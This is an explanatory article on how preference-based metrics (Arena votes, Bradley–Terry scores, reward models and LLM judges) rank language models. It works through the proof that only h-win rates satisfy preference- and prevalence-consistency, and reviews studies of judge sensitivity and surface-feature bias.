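# When preference-based metrics rank language model outputs correctly

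## Preference comparisons and the metrics learned from them

A preference-based metric scores language models by which of two responses people prefer. An evaluator sends the same prompt to two models, shows both responses to a person and records which one they choose. After collecting many such choices, the evaluator computes a score for each model and ranks the models by score. Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many evaluators instead use a trained model to predict which response a person would pick. This is either a reward model, which is trained on past human choices, or an LLM judge, which is a general language model prompted to judge the responses.

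Evaluators turned to preferences because many requests to chatbots have no single correct answer. Software can mark a multiple-choice exam or check whether a program passes its tests, but there is no correct letter of condolence to check a draft against. Most readers can still tell which of two letters they would rather send. A ranking based on such choices depends on who judges and on which prompts and competing models the evaluator chooses, so two careful evaluators can rank the same models in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

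### From a prompt to a vote

The best-known collector of such choices is Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena. In its battle mode, a visitor types a prompt, such as a request for a polite email declining a wedding invitation, and the site shows responses from two models without naming them. The site reveals the names after the visitor votes for one of the responses. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't affect the ranking.

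*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original procedure, which also let visitors choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until they could pick a winner. The researchers used pairwise comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get so many strangers to apply the same grading rubric. Two visitors who like an email equally might give it seven and nine out of ten, but each can still say which of two emails they prefer.

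Each vote leaves a small record: a prompt, two responses and a label for the winner. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe the process behind such records with four probability distributions:

- the query distribution, p(x), which is how often each kind of prompt x occurs;
- one source of responses, p(y₀ | x), which is how likely one competitor is to write the response y₀ to that prompt;
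- the other source of responses, p(y₁ | x), which is the same thing for the rival;
- the preference probability, p(ℓ = 1 | x, y₀, y₁), which is the chance that a voter prefers y₁ to y₀, the label ℓ being 1 when y₁ wins.

The sources are distributions because a language model will usually write a somewhat different email each time. Both sources can be the same model, as they often are in public training datasets. To measure how good one model is, an evaluator judges its responses against those of an opponent, which Zhang and Ranganath call the anchor.

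The evaluator chooses the query distribution and both sources of responses. Even on Arena, where visitors write the prompts, the company decides which prompts count. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists several such decisions. In July 2025 the site strengthened its filter against repeated prompts, which caps the votes counted for the most frequent prompts and removes around 10% of all votes. In March 2026 it began converting a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting the votes from them. These battles start mid-conversation, and their prompts are longer, harder, and more often about coding than before.

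The preference probability depends on where the evaluator collects votes and who votes there, so the evaluator can't choose it directly. For example, the warmer of the two wedding emails might be preferred by 60% of Arena's visitors but only 30% of professional etiquette writers. To measure the etiquette writers' preference, the evaluator would have to collect votes from them.

### From votes to scores

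A plain tally of wins will not rank models that have met different opponents. Winning 60% of battles against weak models may be less of an achievement than winning half against strong ones. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every competitor has a single score and that the difference between two scores fixes the chance of a win. If a and b are the scores of A and B, then

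P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The logarithm of the odds that A beats B is a − b, so odds multiply along a chain of competitors. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33, and their product is 3.5. The Bradley–Terry model therefore implies that A beats C with probability 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78, even if no one has compared the two.

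That assumption is strong because it fixes how far A is ahead of C, as well as their order. Real voters may instead choose A over C 65% of the time, or may even prefer C.

To fit the scores, a computer starts from a guess and calculates, for each vote, the probability that the formula gave to the voter's choice. The penalty for that vote is minus the logarithm of this probability (the cross-entropy loss), and the computer adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. With only two models and 60 wins for A in 100 battles, the difference between the scores settles at the logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41, and the formula returns 0.6. With hundreds of models, usually no set of scores fits every pair exactly. Chiang and colleagues point out that a suitable estimate of the variance keeps the error bars usable even when the Bradley–Terry assumption is false. Usable error bars don't show that the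 models are ranked in the right order, however.

Arena adds to this basic method by giving less weight to votes on frequently shown pairs, because the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allow it to show new and leading models more often than others. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the list. In battles converted from one-model chats, Arena found that voters favoured the response on the left and that models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. It added a term for each bias to the fit to keep both out of the models' scores.

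Since November 2025, Arena has also published a rank spread beside each rank, running from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the model's lower bound. Two models with overlapping spreads count as tied. Arena (then called LMArena) published its ranking code in December 2025, so anyone can rerun the calculation on the votes it releases.

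### Reward models and LLM judges

Reward models can evaluate responses that nobody has voted on, unlike Bradley–Terry scores for whole language models. A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y), which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer.

Training uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, with responses in place of models. Suppose a person has voted on a pair of responses that the network currently scores 1.2 and 0.8. From the difference of 0.4, the formula gives a predicted probability of about 0.60 that the person chose the higher-scored response. If the person chose that response, the penalty is about 0.51 and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the person chose the other one, the penalty is about 0.91 and training raises the lower score relative to the higher. After training on many thousands of pairs,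 the network can score any response, including one from a model that did not exist when people voted.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain why reward modeling needs a network. In the Arena data they describe, 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times. Each model had appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average, which is enough to estimate a score for each one accurately. In the data for a reward model, a given response typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so the network has to predict the score from features of the text.

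The formula assumes that each response has one fixed value for its prompt, that each voter adds a personal bias to that value, and that the difference between a voter's biases on two responses is random noise with a logistic distribution. These assumptions fit poorly when voters disagree for a systematic reason, such as half of them wanting short answers and half wanting long ones, but the reward model still gives each response a single score for all voters.

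An LLM judge needs no such training. The evaluator writes a prompt containing the user's request, the two responses under neutral labels such as A and B, instructions on what to weigh (such as accuracy or helpfulness), and a fixed format for the verdict. A program reads the verdict from the output and counts it as a vote. Careful evaluators run each pair twice, with the responses in opposite order, because a judge can be biased towards whichever comes first. In another version, the judge grades each response separately and the evaluator compares the grades. Chiang and colleagues cite MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks from 2023, as notable early examples of using GPT-4 in place of human voters.

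In Zhang and Ranganath's terms, a reward model or a judge keeps the evaluator's choice of prompts and response sources but replaces the preference probability with an estimate. The result then depends on how closely the estimate matches the preferences of the people it stands for. For example, Arena (2026) reported in September 2026 that LLM judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did.

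### Choosing a response and ranking models

A metric that reliably picks the better of two responses to a prompt may not rank models reliably. Ranking models depends on an average such as the win rate, which is the preference probability averaged over all prompts in the query distribution and over the responses both models would write.

Suppose people compare models A and B on 100 prompts, one vote each, and A wins 55 to 45. One judge agrees with the voters on 90 of the prompts, but all ten of its errors fall on prompts that A won, so it ranks B ahead, 55 to 45. A second judge agrees with the voters on only 70 prompts, but it makes 15 errors on prompts that A won and 15 on prompts that B won, so it has A winning 55 to 45, as the voters did.

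Ranking models by their average reward score relies on the size of the scores as well as their order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model meant for improving a model's outputs only has to put responses in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will serve. That is correct for picking responses, but such a transformation can change which model has the higher average. Suppose model A's responses to two prompts score 9 and 0, and model B's score 4 and 4. A has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. Taking square roots changes no comparison between responses, but A's scores become 3 and 0 and B's become 2 and 2, so B now has the higher average, 2 against 1.5.

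A third way to mix up the tasks is to test whether a model assigns the higher probability to the response people preferred in each stored pair. Zhang and Ranganath object that the model might hardly ever write either response, and they cite earlier experiments in which accuracy on stored pairs correlated only weakly with win rate.

Each of these rankings is correct, in a narrow sense, if it puts models in the order that the chosen people would give on the chosen prompts. A metric can therefore measure preference correctly while ranking a popular but false response highly. Arena evidently sees that some users want more than a measure of preference, since in July 2026 it launched a separate leaderboard that also takes factual accuracy into account. Its leaderboard for agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools), live since June 2026, uses signals such as retries and file downloads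 as well as votes.

### Uses and scale in 2026

Developers use these rankings to advertise finished models, and increasingly to decide what to release. Arena lets them test several unreleased versions under code names and gives them the results privately. It also sells more detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* that this service had brought the company to $100 million in annualized revenue. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports the later funding round. Arena has also used the votes to build a router, released in February 2026, that sends each prompt to the model most likely to handle it well. In October it described training image generators on five million votes.

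In January 2024 Chiang and colleagues had around 240,000 votes on some 50 models. On 22 November 2026 Arena's (2026) leaderboard for ordinary text chat had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the runner-up, and the top fifteen models were within 34 points of each other. If these points follow the chess convention, where a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one, the leader would win about 51% of its battles against the runner-up and about 55% against the model in fifteenth place. With margins this small, a small error in any of the four distributions could change the ranking. On the same day, Gemini 4 Carbon led by only one point when Arena (2026) counted only prompts about software and IT.

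## The two conditions and why only a win rate meets both

Bradley–Terry scores, average rewards and tallies of a judge's verdicts all come from preferences, but they can rank the same models differently. Zhang and Ranganath identify which scores are consistent with both the preferences and the distributions of prompts and responses behind them. They treat an evaluation as a function φ that takes a model, a query distribution, the preference probabilities and an anchor, and returns a single number. They call the function grounded if it meets two conditions, preference-consistency and prevalence-consistency, and prove that only one family of scores meets both.

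### Preference-consistency

Suppose that only one prompt x′ ever occurs, that the model always writes y′ and that the anchor always writes y₀′. A single preference probability then describes the whole evaluation. Preference-consistency requires that

φ = h( p(ℓ = 1 | x′, y₀′, y′) ),

where h is a strictly increasing function. The score doesn't have to equal the preference probability, but it has to go up whenever the probability does. If 60% of voters prefer a warm email to the anchor's email and only 40% prefer a curt one to it, a model that writes the warm email must score higher than a model that writes the curt one. Word count would fail this test, because a model could score well by always writing the longer email even if nearly everyone disliked it.

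The function has to be strictly increasing, so an evaluator can't count a comparison as won whenever more than half of the population prefers the model's response, because preference probabilities of 51% and 99% would earn the same score. Taking the majority vote of three randomly chosen people does meet the condition. If each of them prefers the response with probability p, the majority does so with probability 3p² − 2p³, which strictly increases with p.

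The definition also uses the same h for every prompt. An evaluator who thinks medical questions matter more than wedding emails therefore can't give medical questions a steeper h, and has to weight them more heavily in the query distribution instead.

### Prevalence-consistency

Prevalence-consistency is the rule for combining such single cases into one score. It has three parts, which hold for any weights a and b that are at least zero and add up to 1:

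- Responses: if p(y | x) = a·p₁(y | x) + b·p₂(y | x), the model's score is a·φ(p₁) + b·φ(p₂). A model that answers like model 1 on 90% of occasions and like model 2 on the other 10% gets nine tenths of model 1's score plus one tenth of model 2's.
- Prompts: if p(x) = a·p₁(x) + b·p₂(x), the model's score is a times its score on prompts from p₁ plus b times its score on prompts from p₂.
- Anchor: if p(y₀ | x) = a·p₁(y₀ | x) + b·p₂(y₀ | x), the model's score is a times its score against the opponent p₁ plus b times its score against the opponent p₂.

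Without the part about responses, the score can describe writing that users rarely see. For example, an evaluator might sample ten emails from a model and score only the best. A model that writes nine curt emails and one lovely one would then get the lovely one's score, even though nine in ten users would receive a curt email.

The part about prompts keeps the score tied to the chosen use. Suppose an evaluator decides that 80% of the prompts should be about software and 20% about letters, but then averages the two topic scores equally. The score then reflects an even split between the topics, which the evaluator didn't choose. The score must also use the chosen anchor. If the evaluator picks an even mixture of two rival models as the opponent but counts only the comparisons with the stronger one, the score measures performance against a different opponent.

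### Why the score must be a weighted average

Zhang and Ranganath's Proposition 3.3 states that φ meets both conditions if and only if it is an h-win rate:

φ = Σₓ p(x) · Σ_y p(y | x) · Σ_y₀ p(y₀ | x) · h( p(ℓ = 1 | x, y₀, y) ).

The proof is easiest to follow when there are finitely many prompts and responses, as there are when text has a maximum length. The conditions are stated for mixtures of two parts, but the rule extends to any finite number of parts. A mixture of three parts is a mixture of one part with a mixture of the other two, and the same step can be repeated for larger numbers.

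1. Split the prompts. The query distribution is a mixture of single prompts, each with weight p(x). The model's score is therefore the average of its scores on single prompts, with these weights.
2. Split the model's responses. For one prompt x, the model is a mixture of models that always write the same response, each with weight p(y | x). Its score on x is the average of their scores.
3. Split the anchor's responses in the same way, with weights p(y₀ | x).
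4. Each remaining piece has one prompt, one response and one anchor response. Preference-consistency fixes its score as h of the preference probability.

Multiplying the weights back together gives the formula. Conversely, the formula is a weighted average in each of the three distributions, so it is prevalence-consistent. With a single prompt and single responses, it reduces to h of one preference probability.

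Zhang and Ranganath's proof, in their Appendix B, uses the same approach. It proves the result for mixtures of two prompts, two responses and two anchor responses, then extends it to all discrete distributions in one line. Several subscripts in the printed derivation are wrong, but correcting them doesn't change the result. The proof also has a small gap, because the appendix lets the weights on responses differ from prompt to prompt, while the definition has constant weights. Splitting the prompts first closes the gap, because a single prompt needs only one set of weights. This requires the further assumption that a model's score doesn't depend on how it would answer prompts that never occur.

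Suppose three quarters of the prompts ask for a wedding email and one quarter ask for help with a spreadsheet. For the wedding prompt, the model writes a warm email 80% of the time and a curt one 20% of the time. Voters prefer the warm email to the anchor's with probability 0.70 and the curt one with probability 0.40, so the model's win rate on that prompt is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64. For the spreadsheet prompt, the model always gives the same answer, but the anchor gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. Voters prefer the model's answer to the good one with probability 0.30 and to the bad one with probability 0.90, so the model's win rate is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.60. The overall win rate is 0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.63. For any other h, the evaluator would apply h to the four preference probabilities and keep the same weights.

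The position of h matters. Zhang and Ranganath note that applying a further function to each prompt's average, before averaging over prompts, breaks prevalence-consistency. It can also change the order of the models. Applying a strictly increasing function to the final average also breaks prevalence-consistency but keeps the order. With only two models, the gap between their Bradley–Terry scores is a strictly increasing function of the win rate, so it always favours the same model. The proposition is therefore about scores, and a ranking can be correct by its standard even when the published scores aren't grounded.

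### The conditions leave h open

When h leaves the preference probability unchanged, the h-win rate is the ordinary win rate. The two conditions also allow other choices of h, which can reverse a ranking.

In this example, voters compare responses from models A and B with those from a fixed anchor. They prefer A's responses to the anchor's with probability 0.99 on half of the prompts and 0.30 on the other half, and B's with probability 0.70 on every prompt. All four scores below satisfy both conditions.

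| h applied to each preference probability | Model A | Model B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary win rate) | 0.645 | 0.700 | B |
| Chance that a majority of three voters agrees | 0.608 | 0.784 | B |
| Logarithm | −0.607 | −0.357 | B |
| Log-odds | 1.87 | 0.85 | A |

A ranks first on mean log-odds because log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1. The log-odds of 0.99 are 4.60, and those of 0.30 are only −0.85. Even if voters always preferred A's responses on its stronger half, A's ordinary win rate would be 0.65, still below B's. But A leads on mean log-odds once its preference probability on that half passes about 0.93.

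Many evaluators use log-odds without having chosen them, because ranking models by average reward is equivalent to ranking them by mean log-odds when the Bradley–Terry model describes the voters. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the derivation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a voter prefers y to y₀ are r(x, y) − r(x, y₀). Averaging over the anchor's responses gives r(x, y) minus the anchor's average reward on that prompt. Averaging over the prompts and the model's responses then gives the model's average reward minus a constant that is the same for every model. If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe the voters, average reward can't be interpreted this way.

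Average rewards can mislead when evaluators score models on different prompts. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that preference data can't determine the level of the rewards for each prompt. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. If all models answer the same prompts in the same proportions, this raises every model's average equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. But if one model gets that prompt more often than another, its average rises more even though its responses are no better. Subtracting the anchor's reward on each prompt removes the problem.

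Log-odds are preferable for some purposes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they give the same ranking against every anchor, since changing the anchor shifts every score by the same amount. Reducing the failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a thousand also changes the log-odds noticeably, but barely changes an ordinary win rate.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this stretching is usually a fault. They study a training objective that takes the same average as an h-win rate and subtracts a penalty for moving too far from a starting model. They object that, with log-odds, a small gain near certainty counts as much as a much larger gain near 50%. Going from 0.50 to 0.70 adds 0.85 to the log-odds, and so does going from 0.99 to about 0.996. Unanimous preferences are worse because their log-odds are infinite, and small samples are often unanimous by luck. If the true preference probability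 is 0.8 and three people vote, all three will prefer the same response about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues recommend leaving the preference probability as it is, which keeps every comparison between 0 and 1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the same choice in its analysis of training.

Wang and colleagues raise a similar worry about two responses, one that voters prefer to a reference with probability 0.99 and another that they prefer with probability 0.999. If the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the two responses, and a reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably. But if A's stronger half moved from 0.99 to 0.999, its mean log-odds would rise from 1.87 to 3.03, while its ordinary win rate would rise by less than half a percentage point.

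They fix this by using the logarithm of the preference probability instead of the log-odds. The logarithm flattens near 1 but still falls steeply near 0, so a low probability reduces the sum a lot and a high one can't make up for it. They illustrate this with two properties of a response, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response beats the reference with probability 0.90 on both properties. Another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The sums of their log-odds are nearly equal, but the sum of the logarithms is clearly higher for the response that is good at both.

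The plain win rate has two practical advantages for a ranking that ordinary readers will consult. It is directly interpretable as the chance that a random voter will prefer the model's response on a random prompt. An evaluator can also estimate it by averaging votes, with only one vote per pair of responses. Log-odds require estimating the preference probability for each pair, in practice with a learned model, because a single vote gives infinite log-odds, either positive or negative.

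### The best possible model and the ones being ranked

Zhang and Ranganath also prove, in Proposition 4.1, that if the Bradley–Terry model holds with finite rewards, every strictly increasing h has the same optimum. This optimum has the highest possible win rate against every anchor. The result seems to conflict with the table above, where the winner depends on h.

The proposition concerns only the best possible model. For each prompt, that model writes only responses with the highest reward. Under Bradley–Terry, voters prefer such a response to any given anchor response at least as often as they prefer any other response to that anchor. The best possible model therefore does at least as well as its competitors in every comparison, and applying a strictly increasing h doesn't change that.

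Models A and B are both far from this optimum. A model that answered like A on A's stronger half and like B on the rest would beat both on every row of the table, with an ordinary win rate of 0.845 and mean log-odds of 2.72. But the evaluator has to rank A and B, not this combined model. Proposition 4.1 assumes that the developer can reach the optimum, and the developers of the models on a leaderboard haven't reached it.

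An evaluator can check whether the choice of h matters for a particular pair of models by comparing the share of each model's comparisons in which the preference probability is above a threshold, such as 0.8. If one model's share is at least as large at every threshold and larger at some, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance, every strictly increasing h ranks that model first. A has a larger share than B above 0.8 (50% against none) but a smaller share above 0.5 (50% against 100%), so different functions can give different winners.

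### Should the score be an average at all?

Anyone who wants to measure preference will find it hard to reject preference-consistency. Prevalence-consistency is a more substantive commitment. It requires the evaluator to count things as often as they occur and, less obviously, to combine them by averaging. A minimum or a median can therefore violate prevalence-consistency even when the evaluator uses the right prompts in the right proportions.

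The best reason to average is that many evaluators want to know how often users will be satisfied, and an average measures this. Averaging also preserves rankings when an evaluator combines groups. If A has a higher win rate than B on both software and letters, it has a higher win rate on every mixture of the two. Medians don't guarantee this. Suppose A's preference probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 on three software prompts and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 on three letter prompts, while B's are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 on software and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 on letters. A has the higher median on each topic, but over all six prompts B's median is 0.5 and A's is 0.3.

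Averages are also easy to recalculate for a different use. A reader who sends a model mostly software prompts can take its published win rate on each topic and give software more weight. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes an interface in which users choose slices of the Arena prompts and set their weights. It also notes that preference may be the wrong measure for some slices, such as mathematics, where users might want a score for correct answers instead.

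One objection to averaging is that some people lose out. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides Arena votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. It compares lotteries, which are fixed probabilities for choosing the model that will answer. On the pooled votes, a standard method put all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on average, but this left a significant gap in some languages. The lottery chosen to maximize the lowest win rate in any language group divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. Its lowest win rate was substantially higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

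Khalaf and colleagues also derive their method from requirements. One is that an analyst who can't tell which of two sets of plausible preferences is correct should judge a lottery by its worst result across both. Only one definition meets this and two milder requirements, much as only the h-win rate meets Zhang and Ranganath's conditions. Uniqueness therefore doesn't show which method is right, because each unique answer depends on assuming either an average or a minimum at the start. The disagreement is also limited, since Khalaf and colleagues still use ordinary win rates within each group and refuse only to average across groups whose proportions are uncertain.

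That uncertainty matters for models A and B. B has the higher win rate if the prompts on which A is stronger make up 50% of use, but A leads by 0.714 to 0.700 if they make up 60%. An evaluator who knows only that the share is between 40% and 70% might reasonably choose B, because its win rate is 0.70 whatever the share, while A's could be as low as 0.576.

But sampling noise biases worst-case scores downward. Suppose a model's true win rate is 50% in each of four groups and the evaluator has 100 votes from each. Each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the lowest of the four will on average be about 5 points too low. The smallest groups have the noisiest estimates, so they will tend to determine the ranking. A reasonable compromise is to publish the average together with the win rate in each group that has enough votes.

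An h that penalizes low preference probabilities, such as the logarithm, brings the metric closer to a worst-case score. But h applies to each comparison separately, so it can't identify a group that usually gets mediocre responses.

A median is harder to defend for this purpose because it can hide serious failures. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models use tools in long financial tasks, combines nine metrics for each model. Changing from the mean to the median leaves its ranking of 13 models almost the same, with the same top five. To illustrate the median's robustness, it gives the example of a model whose pass rate falls from 0.530 to zero. The model's mean score would fall to 0.729, but its median would stay at 0.828. This is useful if the pass rate is a faulty measurement, but a serious defect if the model really has stopped passing. A median over prompts can hide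 failures in the same way. A model with a preference probability of 0.70 on 60% of prompts and 0.01 on the rest would still have a median of 0.70.

Averages capture variety poorly. If two poems are equally popular, then under prevalence-consistency a model that always writes one of them gets the same score as a model that alternates between them. For a fixed prompt and anchor, no average over responses can exceed its largest term, so a model can reach the maximum by repeating its highest-scoring response. A thousand parents who ask for a bedtime story could all get the same one, and no individual vote would show the repetition.

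Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show the same weakness in a different metric. Generative perplexity measures how predictable a model's text is to another language model, and lower scores are better. Like a win rate, it averages over single samples, so a model gets the best score by always producing the one most predictable text. Franca and Tong built a generator that repeats the 400 most common tokens (words or pieces of words) in order of frequency and produces the same string every time. It scored 19.6, better than the 20.7 of Plaid, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, and close to the 17.1 of real text. They recommend a set of metrics that includes separate measures of diversity.

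Voters would reject that string, so this trick does not work on a preference-based metric. However, the metric still does not detect when a model repeats a good response. An evaluator who cares about variety can measure it separately, or show voters ten responses from each model side by side and ask which set they prefer. Each set then counts as one response, so the evaluator can average over sets and still meet both conditions.

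Zhang and Ranganath's heading, "Win Rate is the Only Evaluation that can Matter", claims more than they prove. They prove that a score must be an h-win rate if it follows preferences and averages over prompts, responses and opponents. Someone who wants to know how often users with a known mix of prompts will prefer a model's responses should accept those conditions. A public service that has promised to work equally well in four languages has good reason to reject averaging over prompts, because a high average can hide poor results in one language.

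### When an estimate replaces the voters

The formula uses the true preference probabilities. If a reward model or an LLM judge supplies an estimate p̂ instead, the score on the leaderboard is

Σₓ q(x) · Σ_y q(y | x) · Σ_y₀ q(y₀ | x) · h( p̂(ℓ = 1 | x, y₀, y) ),

where q stands for the prompts and responses that the evaluator actually used. Once the evaluator has settled on h, and leaving aside chance variation in the sample, there are four things that can be wrong: the estimate, the prompts, the model's responses and the anchor. For models A and B, an error in any one of them is enough to reverse the ranking by ordinary win rate.

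| What differs from the intended evaluation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| Estimate: the judge halves the log-odds of every preference | 0.652 | 0.604 |
| Prompts: 60% come from the half on which A is stronger | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Responses: the evaluator keeps only the best response to each prompt | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Anchor: B takes the place of the original anchor | 0.566 | 0.500 |

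The row on responses assumes that, on A's weaker half of the prompts, a third of its responses have a preference probability of 0.60 and the rest have 0.15, for an average of 0.30, while B's responses are all equally good. The row on the anchor assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds on each prompt. A then beats B about 98% of the time on its stronger half and about 16% of the time on its weaker half, so A wins the direct comparison even though B does better against the original anchor.

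The judge that halves the log-odds always picks the response that most people prefer, but it underestimates how strongly they prefer it. Its estimates are a strictly increasing function of the true preference probabilities, so its score meets both of Zhang and Ranganath's conditions, but with an h that the evaluator didn't choose. A judge that overrates long or flattering responses can give different scores to two responses that voters like equally, and no choice of h can describe that.

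## Whether the metric responds to quality or to surface features

Preference-consistency requires a reward model or LLM judge to give equal scores to responses that voters like equally well against the same anchor response, and a higher score to a response that they like better. An evaluator can test both requirements by editing a response and checking whether the verdict changes. Swapping two sentences in a wedding email should not change the verdict if nobody minds which comes first, but getting the bride's name wrong should, because it would put most people off.

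### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define a number for each demand. Let J(x) be a judge's verdict on a text x, and let T be an edit that turns x into Tx. Then

- invariance is S = P( J(x) = J(Tx) ), for edits T that leave the correct verdict unchanged;
- sensitivity is R = P( J(x) ≠ J(Tx) ), for edits T that change the correct verdict.

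An ideal judge would have S = R = 1. Both numbers depend on which texts and edits the evaluator tries, and on what the judge is supposed to assess. For example, making an email more formal changes its tone but not its accuracy. The size of an edit doesn't show whether it affects quality, since changing "some" to "all" can make a true claim false, while a complete rewording may leave the claim unchanged.

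A judge that returns the same verdict for every text has S = 1 and R = 0. It passes every test of stability, but it would rank all models as tied. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1, and is just as useless. Chen and colleagues prove that every other combination of S and R is also possible, so a high S is not evidence of a high R. They also object to averaging the two, because both of these useless judges would score 0.5.

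Even S = R = 1 would not guarantee a correct ranking. R counts any change of verdict, so a judge that preferred the email with the wrong name would still count as sensitive. Preference-consistency also requires the verdict to change in the right direction.

### How much seven judges noticed

Chen and colleagues measured S and R for seven LLM judges, testing whether they respond to a scientific claim going further than its evidence. One language model wrote the edits, a model from another family checked that the facts and style had stayed the same, and the judges came from still other families. Three people then compared each edited sentence with the original, without knowing which was which, and decided whether one of them claimed more than the evidence allowed. People made this decision because using a model would only have measured whether models agree with each other. Any two annotators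 agreed about 85% of the time. The final test had 246 edits that made a claim excessive and 96 that left the claim unchanged.

Each judge graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers used a cut-off to turn the grades into verdicts. Moving the cut-off can make a judge more sensitive but less invariant, so they compared the judges at cut-offs where S, the share of harmless edits that left the verdict unchanged, was at least 0.90. At those cut-offs, S averaged 0.945, and R, the share of edits that changed the verdict when they should have, averaged only 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with an R of 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, with 0.093.

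| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Yes | 37.9% |
| Restate one observation as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Yes | 23.5% |
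| Remove a hedge ("may") | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Make the register more formal | No | 5.3% |
| Add or remove lists, bold or headings | No | 2.9% |

The judges were worse at noticing when a claim had become more confident than when it had been broadened to cover more cases. Chen and colleagues count removed conditions, added intensifiers and removed hedges as changes in confidence. These three changed 26% of verdicts on average, compared with 38% for the other four types of change. The difference was in the same direction for all seven judges, although it was only 0.3 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout. The abstract also states that asking a model to be accurate moves the two kinds of exaggeration in opposite directions, but the body of the paper lists that experiment as not yet run.

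These numbers come from a preprint that reports using four domains but doesn't name them or give separate results for each. Its comparison "at matched invariance" sets a minimum for S but doesn't make S equal across judges. Llama 4 Scout and GLM-4.7 Flash both had an S of 0.979, and they might have shown more sensitivity at 0.90. GLM-4.7 Flash couldn't be tested at 0.90 because its grades allowed only two usable cut-offs.

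S also leaves out length, the best-known source of surface bias. Chen and colleagues had planned two kinds of harmless edit that made sentences longer, but dropped both because the annotators disagreed about whether the extra words changed the claim. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found correlations below 0.011 between length and verdict in all 21 LLM judges they audited, which suggests that length bias is now small in such judges.

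The biggest limit for a preference-based metric is that a response can overstate its claims without being unpopular. The annotators had the evidence in front of them and a specific question to answer. A visitor to Arena usually has neither, and might not notice a missing "may". If so, a judge that ignores the missing word predicts that visitor's vote correctly, even though it would judge scientific writing poorly. Testing preference-consistency itself would require repeating the experiment, using ordinary votes to determine which edits matter.

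### Labels that surface features can predict

Developers usually check a judge by counting how often it agrees with stored labels, such as the human votes in MT-Bench. High agreement is less impressive if a program that ignores the substance of a response can predict many of the same labels. Chen and colleagues built three such programs. One used only response length, another used ten simple measurements, including punctuation, digits, capital letters and hedging words, and the third used short runs of characters. For each dataset, they trained the programs on some of the response pairs and tested them on the rest.

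| Label set | What the label records | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human vote | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Which response the dataset marks as better | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Which response the dataset marks as better | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Which response the dataset marks as better | 54.7% |

Guessing would get 50%. The researchers also examined a fifth set, HelpSteer2, but it has no comparable figure because it contains ratings of single responses.

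RewardBench shows how an attempt to remove a length bias can introduce the opposite one. According to Chen and colleagues, its design was supposed to keep the better response from being the longer one, so that a reward model couldn't score well by favouring length. In the released data, the better response is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so a program that always picks the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench avoids most of this problem by including each pair in three styles, which makes style a poor clue to which response is better.

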